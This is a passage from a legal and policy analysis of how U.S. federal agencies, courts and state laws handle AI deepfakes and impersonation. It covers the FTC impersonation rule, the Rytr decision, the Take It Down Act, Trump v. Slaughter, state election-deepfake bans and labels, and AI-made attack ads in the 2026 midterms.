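Impersonating a business or a government agency was illegal long before 2024, as the FTC noted when it finished the rule. The agency wanted the rule because it would provide better ways to recover money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court had held that the FTC could not use its quickest route to court to win refunds for consumers, though it could still get an injunction that way. For refunds, it generally had to win an administrative case first, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known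 the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

When a company or person breaks an FTC rule, the FTC can go to court for refunds without that delay. It can also seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation if the violator knew, or should have known, that the conduct was illegal. It must first offer a penalty case to the Justice Department, but it can sue on its own if the department does not take the case within 45 days. The FCC cannot sue on its own if the department does not act, which is one reason Kramer's fine remains unpaid.

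The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* forbids posing as a government body, a business, or an official or agent of either, and falsely claiming a connection with them. The impersonation must be material and in or affecting commerce, so the rule does not extend the FTC's reach into politics. The rule applies whether the impostor uses a cloned voice, a forged letterhead or a web address that looks official.

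The first case under the rule, in mid-2024, was against a group of companies that allegedly took more than $20 million from student loan borrowers by pretending to work with the Department of Education. In August 2026 the online bill payment service Doxo and its two co-founders agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle claims that they misled customers about fees and used ads to impersonate billers, according to Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees*. A federal judge in Washington state had already ruled partly in the FTC's favor. The FTC sued Doxo in the month the rule took effect, over practices that went back years, so the settlement offers little evidence about the rule itself. Neither case involved a politician or a deepfake.

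### The unfinished proposal to protect individuals

On the day the FTC finished the rule, it proposed two extensions. Its *Proposed Amendments to Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* would have banned the impersonation of individuals and made suppliers liable for providing goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, an impostor would use. The FTC cited AI-generated deepfakes as a reason for the change and voted 3–0 to issue the proposal.

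The supplier clause could have applied to companies that sell voice cloning, but only if they had reason to know about the misuse. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, supported both amendments, citing scams that used celebrities' identities and fake profiles on dating apps. The FTC held a hearing on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of president. The timeline in Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* ends with that hearing, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted the amendments since.

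In September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked whether it should update the rule to address platforms' part in impersonation. The agency wrote in its notice that search engines, social media and online marketplaces had amplified these scams and profited from optimizing ads whether or not the advertisers were legitimate, as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). Truth in Advertising filed a comment in favor of updating the rule on November 30. Its example, described in its *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them*, was a Google search for "passport application" that showed an ad for a private company, Gov+, above the State Department's own site.

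A platform could do more than a voice-cloning company to stop a scam, because it sees the ad, takes payment for it and chooses its audience. But the September notice concerns platforms' role in government and business impersonation, which would leave out most impersonations of candidates. The notice is also only the first step toward a rule. Last time, the FTC took 27 months to get from the equivalent notice to a rule in effect. At the same pace, a rule for platforms would take effect in January 2029, after the next presidential election.

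### A fake candidate who asks for donations

Suppose a scammer makes a deepfake video in which a Senate challenger who has never held office asks for $25 to answer her opponent's attacks. He runs it as a social media ad that links to a payment page that looks like her campaign's. Four thousand people give, and he keeps the money.

4,000 × $25 = $100,000

The FTC could prove deception without much trouble. The video and the page falsely imply that the candidate is asking for donations and that her campaign will receive them. A reasonable supporter could believe this, and people donated because they did. The FTC's charity cases show that it can protect donors as well as shoppers. The nonprofit exemption doesn't cover a man who is enriching himself, and the request for money brings the political message into commerce.

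Getting the donors' money back is harder. The challenger is not a government official, and her campaign is probably not a "business", since the rule uses that word for organizations that provide goods or services. The FTC could ask a court to shut the page down, but it would need another law to seek refunds directly. One possibility is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which bans using false pretenses to get people's bank or card details. The FTC has used that act against other impostors.

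If the FTC had adopted its 2024 proposal, it could seek refunds and penalties for the impersonation itself. If each donor counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $212 million, far more than any court would expect to collect from someone who stole $100,000.

| Fake video | Section 5 | Impersonation rule now | Rule with the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger asks for donations, which a scammer keeps | Applies | Probably does not apply | Applies |
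| Sitting senator offers a fake "federal relief card" for a fee | Applies | Applies, because the scammer poses as a government official | Applies |
| Challenger tells supporters not to vote | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |

FECA's ban on fake fundraising covers the first video too, but the FEC needs four members to enforce it. The Justice Department can prosecute the scammer for wire fraud, and prison is probably a greater deterrent than anything the FTC can do. But any of these agencies would have to find him first. If he is abroad and took the donations in cryptocurrency, the FTC may only be able to get the ad removed.

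### Rytr and the makers of AI tools

The FTC's treatment of companies that sell AI tools changed sharply between 2024 and 2025. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells software that writes text, of providing the means to deceive people and of an unfair practice. The case was one of five in a sweep that the agency called Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had used Rytr's customer review feature to generate tens of thousands of reviews, and that the feature's likely only use was to make fake ones. Rytr settled, and an order that December banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

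A year later, on December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled the order with Rytr's consent. The agency had only two commissioners, both Republicans, and one of them, Chairman Andrew Ferguson, had dissented from the original case. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* described three situations in which a supplier can be liable for other people's deception:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material to use.
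- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The commissioners found that Rytr fit none of them. It had not written deceptive marketing itself, and a customer could use its tool to draft an honest review. The original complaint did not allege that any of the reviews had appeared online, or that Rytr knew of any that deceived people. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the FTC's theory would also condemn makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers, smartphones". The commissioners also rejected the unfairness claim because the complaint had shown no injury. Such a claim requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

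The commissioners were right that the original order was too broad, because it also stopped honest subscribers from drafting reviews. Their argument about knowledge is less convincing. Few people have an honest reason to write thousands of reviews, so a company with those records had at least some reason to suspect a customer. The FTC might have had a stronger case if it had traced a few of the reviews to the sites where customers posted them.

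The three situations also suggest how the FTC would treat a company like Eleven Labs, whose software made the fake Biden recording. Voice cloning has many honest uses, such as dubbing films and restoring speech to people who have lost it, so the product is not inherently deceptive. The company would be at risk if it kept serving a customer after learning that the customer was using cloned voices to steal. This matches the supplier clause in the 2024 proposal, so the FTC could still adopt that clause without contradicting its decision on Rytr.

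The FTC still acts against AI companies for what they say about their own products. It left in place an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and paid $193,000. On the same principle, a voice-cloning company that falsely advertised that its software blocks clones of politicians would probably violate Section 5, even if every clone was used only for politics. The agency has also demanded information from companies that run companion chatbots.

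### The Take It Down Act

Congress gave the FTC a much clearer job in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones that look real. Platforms must let people request the removal of such images, remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies.

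The act gives the FTC several advantages it lacks against political deepfakes. It specifies the harm, the companies responsible and the deadline, so the FTC does not have to show that anyone was deceived or that the image affected commerce. It also extends the FTC's authority to nonprofit platforms, which Section 5 mostly exempts. Each violation counts as breaking an FTC rule and carries a penalty of up to $53,088, so a platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe about $5.3 million.

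If someone posts a fake nude video of a candidate, the platform must remove it within 48 hours of her request, as it would for anyone else. The act does not require the platform to do anything about a fake video of her taking a bribe. Congress could more easily justify requiring platforms to remove the nude video, since intimate images of private acts contribute little to public debate and a person can usually tell at once that she did not consent. A 48-hour deadline for allegedly false political videos would encourage campaigns to demand the removal of genuine ones. Civil liberties groups have warned that the act may already lead platforms to delete lawful images because checking each request takes longer.

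Platforms had a year to prepare before May 19, 2026, when the FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty and opened a website for complaints. It then warned 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to make nude images from ordinary photos, that they had to comply or face legal action, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). FTC staff wrote in the letters that they had reason to believe each site was a covered platform and had not complied.

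The sites might dispute that description. According to the National Law Review, the act covers services that mainly host users' content or that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. A site that sends a fake image only to the customer who ordered it could argue that it does neither.

The law firm Orrick called enforcement "in full swing" in the title of its *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), but the FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the act as of early December 2026. In September, the FTC was still encouraging victims to report platforms that missed the deadline, in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Seven months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of lawsuits does not yet show that the FTC is neglecting the law.

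### The Slaughter case and the independence of the agencies

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Slaughter's dismissal letter cited none of these grounds and described her continued service as "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

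Slaughter sued and won in a federal trial court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal without cause after President Franklin Roosevelt fired one. The federal appeals court in Washington also considered itself bound by that precedent. The Supreme Court then paused the lower court's decision, so Slaughter stayed out of office, and agreed to decide the case before the appeals court had finished (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*).

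On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority, which held that the limits on removal infringe the president's constitutional authority over the executive branch. Supporters of the ruling can argue that voters should be able to hold a president responsible for what agencies do. In a separate case that day, the Court did not allow Trump to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

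Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* predicted that the decision would help Trump control the agencies that regulate campaign finance and communications. The decision has a smaller direct legal effect on those agencies than on the FTC, because neither FECA nor the Communications Act expressly limits the president's power to remove commissioners. But it makes it very difficult for a dismissed FCC or FEC commissioner, such as Ellen Weintraub, to argue that a court should read such a limit into the law.

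The Rytr decision shows that the White House could influence the FTC even before the ruling. The commissioners cited a presidential order on AI and wrote that the White House's AI Action Plan required them to review past FTC orders. Eleven days before the decision, another presidential order had given the FTC a part in the effort to displace state AI laws. But Ferguson had opposed the Rytr order since 2024, so he might well have cancelled it without any instruction.

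The laws still limit how many commissioners can come from one party, but they do not require the president to fill the other party's seats. The FTC can operate with members of only one party, but the FEC needs four votes to open a case, and no party may hold that many seats. This protects candidates from partisan FEC investigations, but it also means a president can stop the FEC from opening any cases, including cases about deepfakes of those candidates, by dismissing commissioners.

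## State laws against election deepfakes

Congress and the federal agencies have left most political deepfakes unregulated, so most of the law on them comes from the states. Texas passed one of the earliest state laws against election deepfakes in 2019. An analyst at the National Conference of State Legislatures told Vermont legislators in April 2025 that 23 states had such laws (Kuckuk, 2025), and Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* counted 28 in January 2026. By October 2026 there were about 31, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026), which cited the conference. Both parties have usually supported these laws, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, though Alaska's legislators removed an election deepfake provision from a bill in 2026.

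Many of these laws can apply to people the FEC cannot reach. The Texas law covers any "person" and one California law covers any "person, committee, or other entity", so a freelance consultant or a super PAC can violate them without working for a candidate or asking for money.

### Labels and bans

At least 28 of the 31 states require some kind of disclosure. In New Mexico and Mississippi, for example, a political ad with a deepfake must carry a clear spoken or visible label. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*.

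A few states ban deceptive deepfakes, usually for a fixed period before an election. Public Citizen argues for acting because a fake released days or hours before a vote leaves no time to debunk it. A fixed period limits the ban to when that danger is greatest and leaves people freer to speak for the rest of the year.

| Ban | When it applies | Who can enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
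|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 30 days before an election | Prosecutors | In force |
| Minnesota | 90 days before an election or party convention | Prosecutors, among others | In force, but under challenge |
| California's AB 2839 | 120 days before an election and sometimes 60 days after | The state and anyone who receives the fake | A court found it unconstitutional |
| Maryland | All year | Only the state | In force since June 2026 |

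Some states also give people a property-like right in their own face and voice. In Montana and Virginia, a candidate could sue over an AI imitation much as a company sues over a stolen trademark. Some of these states exempt political campaigns.

### Who can break these laws, and what it costs them

The laws usually exempt news organizations, online platforms and satire that a reasonable viewer would recognize, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. They differ more on what the speaker must have known or intended. Some states must prove that the speaker intended to deceive, while others can penalize a speaker who should have known that the content was fake.

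In most states, a candidate depicted in a deepfake ad can sue the ad's sponsor to have it taken down. Penalties range from small fines to prison for a felony. In Texas, the offense is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail, according to KEYT, a California TV station.

The Texas law is severe but narrow. A person must both create a deepfake video and cause its publication, so someone who finds a fake and reposts it commits no offense. Because the law covers only video, Kramer's fake Biden robocall would have been legal under it, as was a 2024 mailer with fake images of Dade Phelan, then speaker of the Texas House. The mailer also went out just before the 30-day window opened, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Giovanni Capriglione, who chaired a House committee looking into the matter, suggested that still images might count as video, asking, "what's a video but multiple images played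 really quickly?" A criminal court would be unlikely to accept that reading, and Capriglione said the legislature might need to update the law.

### California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the video a parody, but California Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it. On September 17 Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site the Babylon Bee also challenged the laws. Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025, for different reasons.

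AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deceptive posts about candidates near an election when users reported them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez ruled that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrides AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, provides that a website is not the publisher of what its users post, and it blocks state laws that would treat the site as one. Mendez therefore did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

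Section 230 limits what states can do about platforms, but Congress can make exceptions to it. The Take It Down Act, for example, requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images. Section 230 also does not protect the person who made the fake.

California's AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing realistic fakes of candidates that were "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or chances, as well as certain fakes about election officials and voting equipment. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the law violated the First Amendment. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and noted that its legislature had cited the fake Biden calls. But a law that restricts speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means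 available, and he found that AB 2839 did not.

In his view, the law's most glaring flaw was its breadth, because it covered constitutionally protected deepfakes as well as unprotected ones. He also objected that it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed those that helped, so a supporter could have faked a video of a candidate rescuing a child from a fire. The law also gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than ordinary speakers like Kohls.

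California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud laws, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez replied that those laws require actual harm, while AB 2839 required only a likelihood of it. Even a deliberate lie can have constitutional protection under *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals. Only people harmed by a lie can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let any recipient of a fake sue, including over a repost.

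Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might lose her some votes and win her others, so nobody can say in advance whether it is likely to harm her. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position, even though the video had helped to inspire the law.

Mendez thought that fact-checking could do much of what California's law was meant to do. The state's expert had warned that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter, but the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users correct posts, and to X's chatbot, Grok. This argument is more persuasive for posts on X than for other kinds of fakes, such as Kramer's phone call, because nobody can attach a note to a call.

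In the ruling, Mendez suggested that California could pass a narrower law. It could target lies that actually interfere with voting, target false statements about when, where or how to vote, or allow only the candidate harmed by a fake to sue over it. A law on voting procedures would probably cover Kramer's message that people should "save" their vote for November. It would not cover a fake of a senator confessing to taking bribes, and she would have to sue for defamation instead.

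*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the court losses in California and Hawaii to the lack of exemptions for satire. That was only part of the problem in California, where an exemption for satire would not have fixed the law's bias against harmful fakes or its vague test for harm.

Mendez barred state officials from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, another satirist. His order protects no one else and does not bind the private recipients whom the law allows to sue, though a state court would probably take his reasoning seriously.

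California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on September 19, 2025. Kohls and the other challengers answered the state's brief in March 2026, and their arguments concern AB 2655, according to his lawyers' summary. The court does not appear to have ruled. California's legislators were trying again to regulate AI in campaigns in August 2026, according to The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026), but the state does not appear to have replaced either law.

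In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park also struck down Hawaii's ban, in another case brought by the Babylon Bee (The Washington Times, 2026). The law prohibited deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing "voting behavior". Park found that it discriminated by content and by speaker and restricted protected political speech.

### Minnesota's ban survives for now

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to share a deepfake in the 90 days before an election if the person knows it is fake and intends to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The Texas law also covers intent to influence the result, so a flattering fake can violate either law, which makes both less one-sided than California's. But they still single out speech about elections, so a court would probably apply the same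 strict test.

Neither of the two lawsuits against Minnesota has produced a ruling on that point. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued in September 2024 and asked the court to block the law while the case continued. The federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, refused in February 2026. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask, which weakened her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court agreed that she had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue, according to Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026), so she can continue the case.

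X sued in 2025, arguing that the law violates the Constitution and conflicts with Section 230. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, put the constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls's case, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she rejected the Section 230 claim because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. FindLaw explained that users, not the platform, may face charges under the law. The Section 230 argument had succeeded against AB 2655 because that law imposed duties on platforms.

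The Eighth Circuit's decision removed the reason for the hold, but no court appears to have decided X's free speech claim. Minnesota can still prosecute people under the law and has not yet had to justify it under the First Amendment.

### Why a label may survive where a ban fails

A label rule lets people publish a fake as long as they disclose that it is fake. The Supreme Court has also accepted requirements that political ads identify who paid for them, most prominently in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which also struck down limits on political spending. A state can argue that an AI label similarly informs voters.

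Mendez rejected that comparison for satire, writing that a mandatory disclaimer for parody "would kill the joke". AB 2839 allowed parody if a notice labeled it as manipulated, in letters at least as large as the biggest text in the video. In many of the plaintiffs' videos, the notice would have filled the whole screen. Mendez cited an earlier decision against a San Francisco rule that would have required warnings to fill 20% of the space in soda ads.

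California offered to drop the label's size requirement, but the judge refused to save the label that way. With the rest of the law gone, it would have required labels from satirists but not from people trying to deceive voters. This suggests a state would do better to require a short label on every realistic fake, whoever made it, and exempt obvious parody. The FCC's proposed on-screen notice, in letters 4% of the picture's height, would have left most of the picture clear.

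A law that only requires a label can still lose in court. Montana's Senate Bill 25 requires a disclosure on election messages that contain deepfakes but, as its sponsor Janet Ellis pointed out, does not stop anyone from publishing them (KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*). Dan Bartel, a former legislator, sent mailers attacking three candidates, and all three filed complaints. Ellis said he had altered real photos of the candidates, while his lawyers said the images were not deepfakes.

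Bartel and his political committee sued with the help of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which also represents Kohls. They objected to a government-drafted disclaimer and to vague standards that they said invited politically motivated enforcement (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*). The day before a federal hearing in August 2026, Montana's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, 2026). In September, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee on First Amendment grounds (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

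Montana's case was weak on the facts, because it is hard to defend requiring a label on mailers that the state itself calls satire. It also mattered that Montana, like California and Hawaii, is in the Ninth Circuit, where precedents apply the strictest test even to pure disclosure rules if they cover noncommercial speech. Courts elsewhere may be more lenient, so Montana's loss doesn't necessarily mean that other states' label requirements will fail.

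Under a strict test, states also have to show that labels work, and the evidence for this is weak. Kuckuk told the Vermont legislators that research had not clearly shown that labels work. He said that their effects are small, that the wording matters and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. A campaign therefore has a reason to omit the label, especially if the penalty is a small fine after the election.

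### New Hampshire's answer to the robocall

New Hampshire passed two laws in the summer after the fake Biden calls. House Bill 1596 applies in the 90 days before an election and requires a disclosure on deceptive deepfakes of candidates, election officials and parties. It covers audio as well as video, and a candidate can sue to stop a fake that lacks the disclosure. House Bill 1432 makes it a felony to create or distribute a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, defame or otherwise harm them.

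Neither law could apply to Kramer, who had already made his calls. Complying with the disclosure law would have ruined his plan, because listeners would have learned that Biden never said the words. Kramer argued at trial that the primary was only a straw poll, but that argument would not have helped him against the felony charge, because the offense does not require an election. But prosecutors would have had to prove that he meant to harm Biden, and he would presumably have said again that he wanted to warn the country about AI.

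### Texas's 30-day window and the complaint against Dan Patrick

In September 2026 the campaign of Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, posted two ads with AI-generated video of his Democratic opponent, state representative Vikki Goodwin. They showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Goodwin swore in an affidavit that she was not the person in the video, and on September 19 she filed a criminal complaint with the Travis County sheriff, according to *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026). The ads came down the next day.

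The dispute is over when the 30-day window began. If it is counted back from the election on November 3, it began on October 4, two weeks after the ads came down. Goodwin argued that it should be counted back from the start of early voting on October 19, in which case it would have begun on September 19, the day she filed her complaint. The ads could be illegal only under her reading, and only because they were still online that day.

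Patrick's reading fits the wording of the law better, because the law refers to "an election" and does not mention early voting. Courts generally resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor, which also supports Patrick's reading. Goodwin's reading fits the law's purpose better, because some Texans could vote two weeks before the window opened under Patrick's reading. Federal law requires states to send ballots to military and overseas voters 45 days before a federal election, which in 2026 was September 19.

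Patrick had two other defenses. The law covers only videos made with intent to deceive, and his spokesman called the ads "an obvious parody produced to entertain". He could also argue that the campaign published the ads when it first posted them, and that leaving them online was not publishing them again. This argument would matter even more for a campaign that posted a fake 31 days before an election and left it up until the polls closed.

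The complaint may still have had some effect. Goodwin's communications director said that removing the ads looked like an admission of guilt, but a careful lawyer would also have advised removing lawful ads if a window might soon open. No charges appear to have followed.

A prosecutor would also have faced a constitutional challenge. In *Stafford*, Texas's highest criminal court struck down a neighboring provision that made it a crime to misstate the source of a campaign message. FIRE, a free speech group, argued that newer Texas bills on AI in elections did little to avoid the problems the court found.

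Texas legislators had tried to change the law before Patrick's ads appeared. González's *H.B. No. 401* would have deleted "within 30 days of an election", making the ban apply year-round. Phelan sponsored HB 366, which would have required disclosures on altered media in political ads. It passed the House in 2025 but was never assigned to a committee in the Senate, which Patrick controls, according to the Dallas Observer. Some House members had also worried that it would infringe on free speech. If it had become law, the argument over Goodwin's video might have been about a missing label, which is much easier to check than an intent to deceive.

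### North Carolina, where there is no law to cite

In August 2026 Jessica Bichler, a Democratic candidate for the North Carolina Senate, sent her opponent, Senator Michael Lee, a cease-and-desist letter over his AI-generated ads. Walker noted that North Carolina has no law against using AI in campaign ads, so Bichler could not report a deepfake offense to the police as Goodwin had.

A candidate in her position can threaten a defamation suit. Public figures have to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This is easier than usual with a deepfake because its maker knows the event never happened. She would have a harder time proving that viewers took the ad as fact and that it damaged her reputation, and the case would almost certainly outlast the campaign.

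### Whether any state has won

No state appears to have convicted or penalized anyone under an election deepfake law. Minnesota has had success only in defending its law against lawsuits. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under older laws, and he was acquitted.

In July 2026, Oregon's secretary of state began the first investigation under a 2024 state law that requires campaigns to disclose AI-made content, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). The case, which is still open, concerns a complaint about ads by Jonathan Lockwood, who had lost a primary for the congressional seat held by Janelle Bynum. One ad showed Bynum and the governor with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children. Few viewers would mistake that for real footage, so Oregon may face the same difficulty over satire as Montana.

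Lockwood was also running for Congress, so federal election law could displace state law, an issue that Goodwin's complaint did not raise. FECA displaces state law "with respect to election to Federal office", though states can still punish voting fraud. A federal candidate could argue that a state's AI labeling requirement conflicts with FECA's disclaimer rules. A state ban on lying about the date of an election would be easier to defend. States may also face federal efforts to override their AI laws.

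The clearest success under state law so far is the lawsuit that three New Hampshire voters won against Kramer. Most of their damages came under two state laws on political calls. Neither law mentions AI, and the voters could win under them without proving that the voice was a deepfake.

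## AI-made attack ads in the 2026 midterm elections

The 2026 midterms were the first national election in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads. No federal law required them to label the ads as AI-made, the FEC had no quorum, and the FCC was considering whether to loosen its limits on AI robocalls in the last weeks of the race. A candidate who objected to a fake mostly had to rely on state law, a lawyer's letter or a public reply.

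### How much campaigns spent, and on what

The best-documented figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by October 11 the group had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, backed by more than $137 million in spending. It had detected less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns.

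| Wesleyan's count | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads with no AI disclosure | Ads from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Not given | Not given |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| To October 11, 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% | 81% |

The highest spending figure is $187 million, from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The short article, which credits the journalism institute Poynter, puts the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups, but gives no method. The multiple is consistent with Wesleyan's 2024 figure, so the $187 million may be a later version of Wesleyan's count rather than independent confirmation of it.

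For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project staff find AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looking for AI visuals and deepfakes in the ads they already track on broadcast TV, streaming TV and digital outlets. They use estimates from AdImpact, an ad-tracking firm, for the spending on each ad. They call the result an undercount because outsiders often can't tell whether an editor used AI.

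The method probably also understates the share of ads without a disclosure, because ads with one are easy to find, while unlabeled ads are counted only if a journalist, AdImpact or one of the group's coders notices the AI.

The counts don't measure deception, though, because an ad qualifies even if AI supplied only a handshake shot that the campaign would otherwise have bought as stock footage. Some AI videos are plainly cartoons. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes one in which Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, boxes Donald Trump. Others show events that never happened, such as an ad Walker mentions from Louisiana's Republican Senate primary, in which a candidate buses undocumented immigrants to polling places. Republican ads have also put opponents beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted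 in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

Many of the unlabeled ads needed no label, so the 70% figure is not a rate of lawbreaking. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026), written by two of Wesleyan's directors, attributes the missing disclosures to the patchwork of state laws.

Even at $187 million, AI ads account for less than 2% of total spending for the cycle, which industry forecasts put at $10.4 billion to $10.8 billion, according to *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), an opinion piece by Divya Sridhar. But these totals don't include fakes that candidates post for free, however many people watch them.

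Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan directors, told Rogelberg that Republicans used AI more because their party views the technology more favorably. Axios reported in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that Republicans themselves said the ads were cheaper and easier to make.

### Paxton's fabricated Talarico monologue

In early September Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican nominee for the US Senate, released an ad with an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. The fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue about God and gender. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026), which was sympathetic to Paxton, described the ad as a series of real Talarico statements plus a "fictional monologue" about a nonbinary God. Its headline still credited Paxton with using "James Talarico's own words".

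The mixture in Paxton's ad goes a step beyond an ad that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released in March. That ad also showed an AI Talarico speaking to the camera, but he read out posts that the real Talarico had written on X, according to PolitiFact. The March ad misled viewers about the footage, and Paxton's could also mislead them about what Talarico had said.

The FCC had no authority over Paxton's ad because he did not distribute it by phone and posted it on X, which the FCC does not regulate. His campaign spent almost nothing on advertising between September 8 and 27, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), so most people who saw the ad probably saw it online or in news coverage. If he had bought time on a local TV station, the station would have had to run the ad.

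The FTC would have needed a connection to commerce, and an attack on an opponent's religious views doesn't supply one.

Of the federal agencies, the FEC came closest to having authority over Paxton's ad, because its misrepresentation ban applies to federal candidates and the ad was meant to damage an opponent. But Paxton posted the ad under his own name, so the commission would have had to decide whether a candidate who invents an opponent's words is speaking *for* that opponent, a question it left open in 2024. In any case, it could not have opened an investigation without four members.

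Texas's deepfake law applies only in the 30 days before an election. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) appeared on September 10, 54 days before the vote. Even if the 30 days were counted back from the start of early voting, as Vikki Goodwin argued in her complaint against Dan Patrick, Paxton's ad came out at least nine days before the law would have applied. A prosecutor would also have had to prove intent to deceive and answer the argument that federal law displaces state rules on a Senate race.

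Talarico could have sued for defamation. Paxton would presumably have argued that the invented lines exaggerated real positions and that viewers would not take a man with a crayon literally. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because Paxton could have summarized Talarico's views fairly without faking a recording of him.

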